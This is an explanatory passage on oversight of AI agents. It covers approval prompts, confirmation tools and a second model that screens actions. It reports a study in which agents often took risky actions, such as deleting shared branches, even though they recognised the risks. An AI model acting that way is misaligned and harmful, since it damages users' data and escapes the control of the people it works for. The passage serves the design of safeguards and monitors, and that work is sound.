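Human approval can catch errors that no general rule covers, because the person knows which box they meant. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents a tool that records the customer's confirmation, so a rule can require confirmation before a particular action. They did not measure how much the confirmation step contributed.

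But some people turn approval off, and others approve a command without knowing its effect, as the reports of damaged files described earlier show. It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, and to describe the result of the action when it asks. "Delete 40 branches from the shared server" is much easier to judge than the command that does it.

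A second model can screen actions before they reach a person. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 simulated scenarios in which agents had previously done something risky. The models recognised more than 98% of the risks when asked about them in general terms, but acted safely in at most 26% of the scenarios. Safety instructions in the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of safe action from 9% to 54%. Having another copy of GPT-4o review each action, using a general description of the situation, raised it to 72%. Such a reviewer can recognise that deleting 40 branches is risky, but it would still have to ask the user whether those were the branches to delete.
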